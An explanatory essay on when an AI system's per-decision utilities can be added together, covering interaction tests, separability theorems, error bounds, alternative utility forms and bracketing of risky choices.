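# Adding up an AI system's values across linked decisions

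## What per-decision utilities are and how decisions become linked

A utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent, human or artificial, prefers an outcome. Decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and preferences, uses utilities to compare actions with uncertain results, and designers of AI systems use them to specify the systems' goals. Most of these systems make more than one decision, and a common design gives each decision its own utility and adds them up. This design fails even in a very small case. An assistant has to book a flight and a hotel, each for Friday or Saturday. If the days match, the trip is worth 10. If they don't, the traveller has a bed on the wrong night and the trip is worth 0.

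Suppose the designer splits the job between a flight component and a hotel component, each of which scores its own booking. A Friday flight is worth 10 more than a Saturday flight if the hotel is for Friday, and 10 less if the hotel is for Saturday, so no single score for "Friday flight" can be right in both cases. If the flight component treats the two hotel days as equally likely, it scores both flights at 5 and has no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the hotel component. If each then picks a day at random, the days match half the time and the assistant gets 5 on average, whereas choosing the two bookings together would give it 10.

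### The basic terms

Overall utility assigns a number to each complete set of choices and its results, with higher numbers for the sets that the designer or user prefers. In the example, each of the two matching pairs gets 10 and each of the two mismatched pairs gets 0. A per-decision utility assigns a number to one decision's result without regard to the other decisions. Utility is additive when the overall number always equals the sum of the per-decision numbers, so that for a flight a and a hotel b, U(a,b) = f(a) + g(b).

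Results are rarely certain. The expected utility of a decision is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the airline cancels one Friday flight in five, and a cancelled flight makes the trip worthless, booking everything for Friday has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

A policy specifies what the system does in every situation it may meet. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses graphs whose nodes stand for chance events, decisions and utilities. A policy in these graphs consists of one decision rule for each decision, and each rule sets the probability of each option based on what the system can observe at that point. The policy determines the probability of everything else in the graph, so expected utility is calculated for the whole policy. The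 optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

When decisions follow one another, as in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and numerical feedback), engineers usually call the number for a single step a reward. A discount factor δ multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future, so the total for three successive rewards is the weighted sum r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses δ = 1/2 as an illustration, so that a unit of pleasure tomorrow counts for half a unit today, and a unit the day after for a quarter. If δ = 1, rewards count equally whenever they arrive.

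### Why the scale has no natural zero or unit

Utility numbers come from preferences, which don't fully determine the scale. The standard way to measure utility, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern rediscovered in 1944, uses gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and we vary the chance of Cardiff until the two options seem equally good. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

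The traveller's preferences don't fix the numbers at the two end points. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, and it describes the same preferences equally well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on these scales, and "twice the utility" is meaningless for the same reason. The ratios between differences stay the same when the scale changes, and that is enough for comparing averages. A ranking alone is not enough. The encyclopedia gives one pair of equally likely outcomes the numbers 2 and 4, and another pair 0 and 5. The first pair has the better average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four outcomes unchanged but gives the second pair the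 better average, 5 against 3.

The free zero is usually harmless when adding scores. Adding 100 to every flight score raises every total by 100 and changes no choice. The exception is a system that can choose how many decisions to take, since adding 1 to every reward raises the total for a long run more than for a short one. The free unit is a bigger problem, because multiplying the flight scores by 100 makes the hotel scores hardly matter, even though each component still ranks its own options as before. In the encyclopedia's example, two people may have identical preferences over the three cities, including the same 3/4, while one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. Similarly, when two components' scales are measured separately, somebody has to decide how much of one score is worth a unit of the other.

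The *Factored Utility* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* gives one way to make that decision explicit. Each feature of the outcome gets a weight and a local utility, which runs from 0 at the feature's worst value to 1 at its best. The weights add up to 1, and they set all the exchange rates between features. Without such a convention, the split is not unique, because moving a constant from one term to another leaves the total unchanged.

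### Four things called independence

Writers use "independence" for at least four conditions, and much confusion about when per-decision utilities can legitimately be added comes from mistaking one condition for another.

Independence of value means that the worth of one result does not depend on another result. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates how easily this fails with the example of someone choosing between a small central flat and a larger, cheaper one in the suburbs. Scores for location, size and cost give the central flat −2 and the suburban one 0. If a short commute and getting up later are scored separately, the central flat wins by 0 to −2, but this counts the location three times. Location and cost should still be scored separately, even though they may be closely correlated in the housing market, because the worth of a good location does not vary with the rent.

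The condition comes in different strengths. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, describe an agent for whom being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, healthy but poor 2, wealthy but ill 1, and neither 0. At any fixed level of wealth, this agent prefers the gamble with the better chance of health, and the same goes for wealth at any fixed level of health. This is a kind of independence, but the agent's utilities still can't be split into a value for health plus a value for wealth. Suppose one gamble makes all four combinations equally likely, and another gives both goods or neither at even odds. Each offers a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, but their expected utilities are 2 and 2.5. Additive independence is the stricter condition that only the chances of each decision's own results matter, not how the results pair up. Bacchus and Grove state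 that it holds exactly when the utility can be written as a sum.

Two results have independence of chance, the ordinary independence of probability theory, when learning one does not change the probability of the other. Two decisions have independence of cause when changing one would not change the other's result. Two delivery vans in the same storm are likely to be late together, so their arrival times are dependent in chance, although neither van delays the other.

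The independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern is one of four conditions on an agent's preferences. It concerns the ranking of lotteries, which is a separate subject.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
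- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, provided that both lotteries give the same thing C otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function exists by whose expectation the agent ranks lotteries, and that the function is unique apart from its zero and unit. (*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, that a lottery over lotteries is as good as the single lottery with the same final chances; the encyclopedia treats this as a technical assumption.)

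Each of the four axioms can be disputed. It is debatable whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty. Some people reject continuity because they say they would not accept any chance of death for ten dollars, though they would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note. The best-known objection to the independence axiom is a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. But when the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. No utility function fits both preferences, and they violate the axiom because the 66 tickets pay the same under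 both options in each choice and so should make no difference.

However that dispute is resolved, the axiom has no bearing on whether the utilities of a flight and a hotel add up, because the prizes of a lottery exclude one another. HET Website's *The Early Debates* gives the example of a travel agency whose customer may receive only one of a ticket to Paris, a ticket to London or vouchers for a London theatre. The vouchers would be worth more with the London ticket, but the customer cannot receive both, so that extra value does not affect the ranking. The booking assistant, with its utilities of 10, 0, 0 and 10, satisfies all four axioms as long as it maximises expected overall utility. The theorem based on these axioms supports adding utilities across possible outcomes, weighted by probability, but not adding them across decisions.

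### Five ways decisions become linked

Decisions are linked when the value, options or chances of one, or whether it is made at all, depend on another. The table lists five such links. A "yes" in the third column means the link by itself does not rule out adding the per-decision utilities.

| Link | Example | Can overall utility still be a sum? | Can the decisions still be taken separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
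| Interacting results | An assistant books a flight and a hotel for one trip | No | No |
| Shared budget | Two coding agents draw on one allowance of computing time | Yes | No: what one agent uses, the other loses |
| Earlier choice changes later options or information | A repair agent can run a diagnostic before it picks a fix | Yes | No: the early choice has to count its effect on later rewards |
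| Shared luck | A dispatcher sends two vans into the same storm | Yes | Yes, while utility is additive |
| One program makes many choices | One model answers the same question in thousands of conversations | Yes | No: a change to one answer changes them all |

One result can raise or lower the value of another. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, which also uses the example of a plane and a hotel on the same day, calls them complements because each is worth more to someone who has the other. Two outings on one day are usually substitutes, since a traveller who enjoys the first may have no energy for the second. They become complements if both are far away but close to each other, because two outings may justify a journey that one would not. Additive utility assumes that results are neither complements nor substitutes, and the next section gives a test for this.

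A designer can restore the sum by changing which items are scored, but the choices stay linked. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day, so the worth of Tuesday's glass depends on Monday's. The textbook suggests that this person's basic desires concern something more than wine on each day, and that an adequate list would also record whether they had wine the day before. Similarly, the assistant's utilities add up again if the designer scores "hotel on the day of the flight" instead of "hotel on Friday". But the new item depends on both bookings, so the assistant still can't choose them separately, which was most of the reason for wanting a sum.

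A shared budget links decisions without preventing their utilities from being added. Suppose two coding agents share ten hours of computing time and each would do best with eight. The value of their work may simply add, but they cannot both have the eight hours they would choose alone. A later section covers ways to hand such choices back to separate components.

Sometimes an earlier decision matters only because of its effect on a later one. Van Merwijk and colleagues study the value of information, which is the best expected utility available when a decision can depend on some observation minus the best available when it can't. If correctly guessing a fair coin toss earns one point, observing the toss first is worth 0.5, because it raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. In their example with two decisions, there are two hidden bits, and a coin toss marks one of them. The first decision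 determines which bit the second decision gets to observe. The second then names one of the bits and states its value, earning a point if the value is right and another if the bit is the marked one. If the first decision can depend on the coin toss, it can reveal the marked bit, and the total is always 2 points. Otherwise, the expected total is below 2. Both points depend directly on the second decision. The first has no term of its own in the sum, so a component that scored it only by its immediate result would rate all its options equally.

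Shared luck alone does not link decisions whose utilities add. Suppose each of two vans has an even chance of getting through and each delivery is worth 10. The expected total is 5 + 5 = 10 whether the vans face separate weather or arrive or fail together in the same storm, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the results are correlated. The dispatcher can therefore decide about each van separately, unless news of the first arrives before the second leaves, in which case information links the decisions. But suppose both vans carry the same medicine and the hospital needs only one delivery. If at least one arrival is worth 10, the expected value is 7.5 with separate weather and 5 with a common storm. The correlation now matters because the deliveries are substitutes. A designer who thinks losing both vans is more than twice as bad as losing one has therefore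 already given up additive utility, perhaps without noticing.

When one program makes many choices, we should assign value to the policy that all of them follow. A later section covers the copies that run it.

### Why designers assume a sum

The simplest reason to use a sum is that somebody has to answer fewer questions. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent with desires about ten yes-or-no matters, which combine in 1,024 ways. Without further structure, each combination may need its own number. A sum needs at most twenty numbers, one for each answer on each matter, or ten if every "no" counts as zero. The questions are also easier, because with a fixed scale for each term, a user can judge hotels without thinking about flights.

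Planning also gets faster, because a program can compute the expected utility of a sum from the probabilities of each term's own results, without the probabilities of all their combinations. Using terms that each involve only a few variables already saves a good deal of computation, and Bacchus and Grove expect the largest savings where the structure of the utility resembles that of the network holding the probabilities. Learning gets faster too. A system that receives one score at the end of a hundred steps has to work out which steps earned it. A reward at every step narrows that search and speeds up learning, but the system learns the wrong behaviour if the rewards leave out an interaction.

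Convenience does not make the sum correct. The book chapter *Separability* says that an option can be judged by only part of its results only if ranking options by that part agrees with ranking them by all their results. Bacchus and Grove found that earlier work on decision graphs had generally used sums without explaining them by any kind of independence. Van Merwijk and colleagues still define overall utility as the sum of a graph's utility nodes, which is safe as a definition because one node may depend on several decisions. If a designer gives the assistant a single node for the whole trip, with arrows from both bookings, it will book matching days. The loss occurs when the designer instead draws a separate node for each booking.

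## Testing whether overall utility is a sum, and what to use if it is not

A designer who has given two decisions separate scores can check the split with four numbers. For two decisions with two options each, the interaction term is

U(a,b) + U(a',b') − U(a,b') − U(a',b).

In the trip example, let a and b be the Friday flight and the Friday hotel, and a' and b' the Saturday ones. The term is 10 + 10 − 0 − 0 = 20. It measures how much one option's advantage shifts when the other decision changes. When the hotel changes from Friday to Saturday, the Friday flight goes from 10 ahead of the Saturday flight to 10 behind it, a shift of 20.

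Utility is additive exactly when this term is zero. If U(a,b) = f(a) + g(b), then f(a), f(a'), g(b) and g(b') each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Conversely, if the term is zero, we can construct scores that reproduce all four utilities. A flight's score is its utility with hotel b, and a hotel's score is the utility it adds, compared with hotel b, when the flight is a. A positive term means that a and b are complements, and a negative one means that they are substitutes. The term's size depends on the unit of the scale, so we should compare it with the range of the utilities. Four numbers between 0 and 10 can't produce a term above 20, so the matching days are as far from a sum as that scale allows.

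A user who can't put numbers on whole trips may still be able to compare two lotteries: a coin toss between (a,b) and (a',b'), and a coin toss between (a,b') and (a',b). Both give each flight and each hotel an even chance, so they are equally good under additive independence. Their expected utilities differ by half the interaction term. For the traveller, one lottery guarantees matching days, worth 10, and the other guarantees a mismatch, worth 0. Peter Fishburn's 1965 article *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* defined independence through gambles of this kind. Most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria already relied on independence, often implicitly. A later section covers tests of deployed models with similar questions.

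### Testing more options and more decisions

With longer menus, the term has to be zero for every pair of flights combined with every pair of hotels. Five flights and four hotels make 60 such combinations, but 12 checks are enough. The designer picks one flight and one hotel as a baseline, then tests each of the other four flights with each of the other three hotels against that baseline. If all 12 terms are zero, the utility of any trip equals the utility of its flight with the baseline hotel, plus the utility of its hotel with the baseline flight, minus the utility of the baseline trip.

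With three or more decisions, the designer has to test each pair while holding the others fixed, then repeat the test with the others set differently. Consider a software release that is worth 10 if three modules are all finished and 0 otherwise. While the third module is unfinished, the other two have an interaction term of zero, because every combination is worth 0. Once the third is finished, the term is 10. A designer who tests every pair with everything else unfinished will therefore find no links. Ten yes-or-no decisions require checking 1,013 independent conditions, because the full table has 1,024 numbers and a sum has only 11 free parameters. Checking a random sample of these conditions can reveal a link but can't establish that there are none.

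Several theorems let a designer infer many of these conditions from a few. They rest on separability. A group of decisions is separable from the rest if the ranking of its options stays the same however the rest turn out. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, preferences are weakly separable if this holds for each decision alone and strongly separable if it holds for every group. Suppose a tenant prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. These preferences are not strongly separable, because the ranking of size and location together depends on the rent. They can still be weakly separable, because weak separability only restricts preferences between flats that differ in one respect.

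The best-known theorem is Gérard Debreu's from 1960, reprinted in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013). If at least three decisions matter and the preferences are complete, transitive and strongly separable, then some sum of per-decision scores gives the same ranking. The classical proofs also need finely graded options. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, they assume either that the options form a continuous range or that a change in one decision can exactly offset a change in another. These assumptions are stronger than necessary, but the conditions that are both necessary and sufficient can hardly be tested. Without finely graded options, a system that picks from short menus can pass every separability test and still have a ranking that no sum reproduces.

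With only two decisions, weak and strong separability coincide, and a failure is easy to construct. An agent chooses how much effort to put into testing and into documentation. The table ranks the nine combinations from 0 (worst) to 8 (best).

| | Light documentation | Medium documentation | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light testing | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium testing | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Full testing | 5 | 6 | 8 |

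More testing is always better, and so is more documentation, but no sum gives this ranking. Light testing with medium documentation ranks above medium testing with light documentation (2 against 1), and medium testing with full documentation ranks above full testing with medium documentation (7 against 6). If the scores were sums, we could add these two inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides. Light testing with full documentation would then have to rank above full testing with light documentation, but it ranks below it (4 against 5). Double cancellation, the extra condition that Debreu's theorem needs for two decisions, rules out this pattern.

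William Gorman's theorem of 1968 reduces the number of groups of decisions that must be tested for separability. If two groups overlap and each is separable from everything outside it, then their overlap, their union, each remainder, and the two remainders together are also separable. For ten decisions in a row, checking the nine neighbouring pairs therefore covers all 1,022 groups that contain some but not all of the decisions, though each check must hold at every setting of the other eight decisions. *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Wellman and Doyle, 1992) applies the theorem to AI planners, whose builders commonly add up achievement values and subtract costs and penalties without giving the total a precise meaning.

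When outcomes are uncertain, the ranking of lotteries matters as well. A group of decisions is utility independent of the rest if the ranking of lotteries over its results stays the same wherever the values of the rest are fixed. If every group is utility independent of the rest, overall utility is either a sum or, apart from a constant, a product of per-decision functions. Bacchus and Grove take this main result from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. One coin-toss comparison, with options that differ in value, then shows which form applies. If only the single decisions are utility independent, utility takes a multilinear form, which may need a separate constant for every combination of decisions.

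Shared budgets complicate these results because they make some combinations impossible. A theorem of Fishburn's, which Bacchus and Grove use in one of their proofs, still applies in this case. It says that utility is additive over the possible combinations exactly when any two lotteries over them are equally good if they give the same probabilities to the options in each decision. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* proves that the theorem that utility is either a sum or a product needs two further conditions when some combinations are impossible.

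A sum can be correct only because the budget is small. If the budget covers at most one of two upgrades, the possible results are neither upgrade, the first alone, and the second alone, and a sum can match any three numbers assigned to them. Adding the same scores may give the wrong total once the budget is large enough to buy both.

### Why a ranking without risk is easier to represent

When there is no risk, a designer can replace utilities with any other numbers that keep the options in the same order. For example, suppose a survey robot's value is the distance it covers, and the designer chooses a motor for 1 or 4 km/h and a battery for 1 or 4 hours. The possible distances are 1, 4, 4 and 16 km. The interaction term is 1 + 16 − 4 − 4 = 9, which isn't zero, so distance is not a sum of a motor score and a battery score. But distance is speed times time, so its logarithm is the logarithm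 of speed plus the logarithm of time. Taking logarithms of positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the designer can rank all four robots correctly by adding these two scores.

Using the sum of logarithms stops working when the parts are uncertain because, as Wellman and Doyle explain, only a change of zero or unit then preserves every choice. A coin toss between the best and worst robots gives an average distance of 8.5 km, while one between the two mixed robots gives 4 km. Both lotteries have the same average sum of logarithms, so a buyer who relied on it might choose between them at random. If the buyer cares about average distance, that would lose 2.25 km on average compared with choosing the first lottery.

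Paul Weirich's chapter *Separability* contains a similar case with baskets of apples and bananas. More apples are always better, but each extra apple adds less utility when the basket holds many bananas. The ranking of baskets whose contents are certain is separable, but the number of bananas can still affect which gambles on apples someone prefers.

No rescaling helps with the matching days. Which hotel is better depends on the flight, and this stays true under any rescaling that keeps the trips in the same order, so no sum can rank them correctly. Weirich's example of two gloves has the same structure, because whether a left or a right glove is better depends on which hand the other glove fits.

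A designer can look for reversals before measuring anything. If changing one decision reverses the ranking of another's options, no per-decision scores will add up to a correct overall ranking. If no rankings reverse but the interaction term isn't zero, a rescaled sum may still rank outcomes correctly when they are certain, but not lotteries over them.

### What a wrong sum costs

A sum that is slightly wrong may be good enough. Suppose its total S differs from overall utility U by at most e on every joint choice. The system picks the choice y with the highest S, while the best choice is really x. Then

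U(y) ≥ S(y) − e ≥ S(x) − e ≥ U(x) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that y has the highest score. The loss is therefore at most 2e. The same bound holds for expected utilities and whole policies, because the average of errors no larger than e is also no larger than e.

For two decisions with two options each, the best possible sum has a largest error equal to a quarter of the interaction term's size. Any sum has an interaction term of zero, so the four errors, combined with the same pluses and minuses, equal the interaction term of U. If each error is at most e in size, the interaction term is at most 4e in size, so e must be at least a quarter of that size. Spreading the error evenly over the four combinations of options reaches this minimum. In the trip example, the best sum gives every trip 5, which is 5 too low for the matching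 days and 5 too high for the others. The bound on the loss is 10, and the assistant does lose 10 if it breaks the four-way tie by choosing mismatched days.

The loss is often smaller than the bound, or zero. In Bacchus and Grove's example of health and wealth, the utilities are 5 for both goods, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. The interaction term is 2, and the best sum errs by 0.5 on each outcome. It gives 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5, so it still ranks the four correctly. The sum can lead to a wrong choice when the options are close. Wealth adds 3 to a healthy agent's utility, but the sum gives 2. If getting wealth also lowers the agent's utility by 2.1, an agent that follows the sum turns it down and loses 0.9.

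Diliberto and Straus published a general formula for longer menus in 1951, and Ismailov (2007), in *On the theorem of M. Golomb*, extends it to any number of decisions. With two decisions, we take a closed path through the table of utilities that alternates between changing the row and changing the column. We add the utilities at its corners with alternating signs and divide by the number of corners. A path with four corners gives a quarter of an interaction term. The largest result over all such paths is the error of the best sum. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) points out that the formula is hard to evaluate because it ranges over all closed paths. For a finite table, a linear program (a standard method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints) can find the best sum directly.

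With more than two decisions, the paths are replaced by weighted sets of combinations, chosen so that the weights of the combinations containing any given option add up to zero. Michael Golomb had proposed the formula for this case, but his proof had a gap, and Ismailov proved a stronger version. One of Ismailov's examples has five points and fits the release that needs three modules. The finished release gets a weight of 2, each of the three combinations with exactly one module missing gets −1, and the combination with none finished gets 1. The weighted utility is 2 × 10 = 20 and the sizes of the weights total 6, so every sum is off by at least 20/6 = 3⅓ on some combination. The sum that achieves this minimum starts at −3⅓ and adds 3⅓ for each finished module.

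Suppose each module costs 3 to build. An agent that follows this sum builds all three, which is correct, since the release is worth 10 and costs 9. But if the third module turns out to be impossible to build, the agent still builds the other two, because each seems to bring a profit of ⅓. It spends 6 on a release worth nothing, a loss close to the bound of 6⅔.

Small links between decisions can also add up to a large error. Suppose that each of ten yes-or-no decisions is worth nothing alone, but each pair of yeses adds 1. With only two decisions, the best sum is off by up to 0.25. With all ten, there are 45 pairs, and the best sum is off by up to 6.25.

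### When a choice changes the number of decisions

The arbitrary choice of zero on a utility scale can change how runs rank when a system adds up utility over steps and can make the run longer or shorter. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Aggregating utility across time* compares a life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a life of one stage worth 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 to 10. If we subtract 2 from every stage, the long life totals −11 and the short one 8. The ranking reverses, although the differences in value between stages are unchanged.

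Discounting only moves the point at which this happens. With a discount factor of 0.95, eleven stages of 1 total about 8.6, which is less than the single 10, but fourteen stages total more than 10. The designer can fix the zero by giving it a meaning, for example that a stage worth 0 is as good as having no further stage. The subtraction is then no longer allowed, and somebody has to judge which stages are better than stopping. This does not answer Schwarz's other objection, which is that a sum ranks a very long, barely tolerable life above a short and happy one if the long life has enough stages, though it is surely not irrational to prefer the short one.

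Averaging removes the dependence on the zero point but has other strange results. A long life at −10 per stage has a better average than a single stage at −11. Schwarz also considers six stages of 10 followed by either one miserable stage of −5 or three acceptable stages of 3. The averages are about 7.9 and 7.7, so the miserable ending ranks higher.

The same problem affects scores for accuracy. In another of Schwarz's examples, a fair coin decides how long someone will live after waking up, and that person never learns how it landed. Let x be the probability they give to heads. Heads leads to one belief state, with a squared error of (1 − x)², and tails leads to many, each with an error of x². If tails leads to nine, the expected total is lowest at x = 0.1, although the coin is fair. Averaging the errors also fails in a version where a survivor soon learns that the coin landed tails, because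 the error then disappears from most of a long life. The best average then comes from waking up confident of heads.

For practical decisions, Schwarz concludes that utility should attach to the whole sequence of stages. Utility then measures how strongly the agent prefers that sequence to others, without assuming that each stage has its own value. This allows for someone who cares how a chess game goes as well as who wins it. Since preferences may change along the way, the ones that count for a choice are those the agent has when making it. Schwarz doesn't think this solution works for accuracy, which belongs to a belief state at a particular time.

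### Whether preferences ought to be separable

Weirich defends separability as a norm for ideal agents, meaning rational agents with unlimited cognitive powers. He distinguishes this norm from the claim that separability holds in fact, which needs evidence. The theorems of Debreu and Gorman can't establish the norm, because they assume that preferences are separable and show that a sum can represent them. Such a sum may not measure how strongly the agent desires each part. Similarly, the probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, even though its logarithm is a sum.

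One of his norms is that a rational agent's ranking of possible futures should agree with its ranking of whole worlds, whatever the past was, so it can ignore sunk costs. Habits are consistent with this norm. For example, years of training make tennis more enjoyable for a professional, which raises the value of both a future with tennis and the whole world that includes it, so the two rankings still agree.

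The other norm concerns basic desires, which are desires for things an agent wants for their own sake. If an agent has basic desires for health and wisdom, and health matters more, Weirich argues that it matters more regardless of which other basic desires are fulfilled, because the reasons for each desire are independent. He uses this independence to justify adding the values of fulfilled desires. He denies that the argument is circular, because independent reasons are not the same as independent utilities. He also thinks a sum is useful beyond separability, because separability alone can't rank two worlds when one has the better past and the other the better future.

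Weirich and Schwarz disagree less than it seems, because they are discussing different sums. Schwarz objects to adding up the stages of a life, whereas Weirich adds up the fulfilment of basic desires, one of which may be for a short and happy life. Any counterexample to separability can be handled by adding another basic desire to the list, as with the glasses of wine in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. This makes the norm hard to refute but less useful to a designer, since fulfilling a desire such as the one for a short and happy life still depends on many decisions.

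Under Weirich's definition of separability, a ranking can be the same in every context and still differ from the ranking of the options in isolation. For example, one dash of pepper may taste better than two when eaten alone, even though two taste better than one on either of two salads. A component that learns its scores in isolation could therefore get a ranking that is wrong in every combination. Designers should measure the scores for each decision with the other decisions in place.

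### Products, overlapping groups and whole histories

If the test fails and the possible loss is too large, the designer needs a richer form than a sum. The table shows how many numbers each of four forms needs for ten yes-or-no decisions, with the score of a single "no" set to zero where the form allows it.

| Form | Overall utility | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀ | 10 |
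| Product | (1 + Ku₁)(1 + Ku₂) … (1 + Ku₁₀) = 1 + KU | 11 |
| Overlapping neighbouring pairs | f₁(1,2) + f₂(2,3) + … + f₉(9,10) | 36 |
| Full table | a separate number for every combination | 1,024 |

For two decisions, the product form is U = u₁ + u₂ + Ku₁u₂, where the constant K is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero for a sum. Suppose two backups each work with a chance of 0.9 and fail independently, and utility is the chance that at least one works. Both fail with a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so together they are worth 0.99, whereas a sum would give an impossible 1.8. With K = −1, the product form gives the correct value, 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99. The second backup adds only 0.09, so if each costs 0.2, only one is worth buying. Under a sum, each backup would add 0.9, so buying both, and then more, would seem worthwhile. In the health and wealth example, K is 1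 and the total is 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

A product needs one more constant than a sum, and it is worth using when all the decisions serve a single goal and a better option stays better whatever else the system chooses. Backups fit this description, as do the steps of a process that must all succeed. As with the two vans in the storm, it matters whether failures have a shared cause. If one fault always disables both backups, the pair is worth only 0.9.

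Scores without limits can also cause reversals, where a better second result makes the total worse. This happens when u₁ goes far enough in the wrong direction to make u₂'s multiplier, 1 + Ku₁, negative. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, show that when utility has no upper or lower limit, the forms they study either become sums or contain such reversals. A product is therefore safer for bounded quantities like probabilities than for open-ended profits and losses.

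Bacchus and Grove note that a product, unlike a sum, does not clearly reduce the work of computing expected utility. If only single decisions are utility independent, the multilinear form is available, but for ten yes-or-no decisions it needs about as many numbers as the full table. It is much smaller than the table when each decision has many options. Ten decisions with five options each have 9,765,625 combinations, while the multilinear form needs roughly a thousand constants and ten short lists of scores. Wellman and Doyle describe a compromise that nests the forms in a tree, for example by using a product within one group of decisions and the multilinear form to combine that group with the rest.

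Generalised additive utility is still a sum, but its terms can share decisions. For example, ten maintenance jobs in a row may affect each other only when they are neighbours, because each job leaves the machine in a state that suits some follow-up jobs better than others. If each job has two options, each of the nine neighbouring pairs needs a table of four numbers, 36 in all. Bacchus and Grove prove that utility has this form exactly when any two lotteries that give the same probabilities for every pair's joint results are equally good. Calculating expected utility therefore requires only those joint probabilities. A program can also find the best plan quickly by working backwards. It records the best choice for job ten given each option for job nine, then the best choice for job nine given each option for job eight, and so on back to the first job.

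Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could recognise this condition directly, and they suggest building the structure from simpler judgements. The designer draws a graph with a point for each decision and joins two points if their interaction term is nonzero for any fixed choice of the other decisions. Utility is then a sum with one term for each group of points that are all joined to one another, where no other point can be added to the group. The designer can test the pairs one at a time, because if one valid sum leaves out one interaction and another valid sum leaves out a second, some valid sum leaves out both. The resulting sum is not always the simplest. If three decisions interact in pairs but not as a trio, all three points are joined and the method gives one table for the whole group, although three smaller tables would be enough.

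Overlapping groups are worth the extra numbers when each decision affects only a few others, as on a trip with many stops, where each hotel has to match the flights before and after it. For one flight and one hotel, the table for the pair is already the full table, so the designer should fill in its four numbers.

Utility over whole histories assumes nothing about how the steps combine, so it can represent the short and happy life or a preference for elegant chess. But twenty yes-or-no steps have more than a million histories, so a table soon becomes impractical, and the designer needs a person or program that can judge a finished run. Using whole histories is reasonable when runs are short or easy to judge at the end. It is hard to avoid when the system controls the length of the run and a sum over steps would reward it for the wrong length. Often a short record of the past is enough. A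 week of drinking or not drinking wine has 128 histories, but if each day's value depends only on that day and the one before, a table of four numbers can score every day. A later section covers rewards that depend on longer histories.

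## Deciding how many risky decisions to evaluate together

After choosing the form of overall utility, a designer must still decide how many decisions the system evaluates at once. The system can judge decisions one at a time (narrow evaluation) or all together (broad evaluation), which economists call narrow and broad bracketing. Gambles for money illustrate the difference because their payoffs add up, so if judging two gambles separately leads to a bad combination, the cause must be how the chooser treats risk.

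In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 students the two decisions in this table and asked them to read both before choosing.

| Decision | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| Second | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

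Each popular answer looks reasonable on its own. Option A gives up $10 of expected gain for certainty, and D has the same expected loss as C but some chance of escaping it. However, 73% of the students chose both A and D, and this pair is worse than B and C, which only 3% chose. A and D together give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 − $240 = $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 − $750 = $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The probabilities are the same, but B and C leave a student $10 better off in both cases. Economists say that B and C dominate A and D, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose B and C, whatever their attitude to risk.

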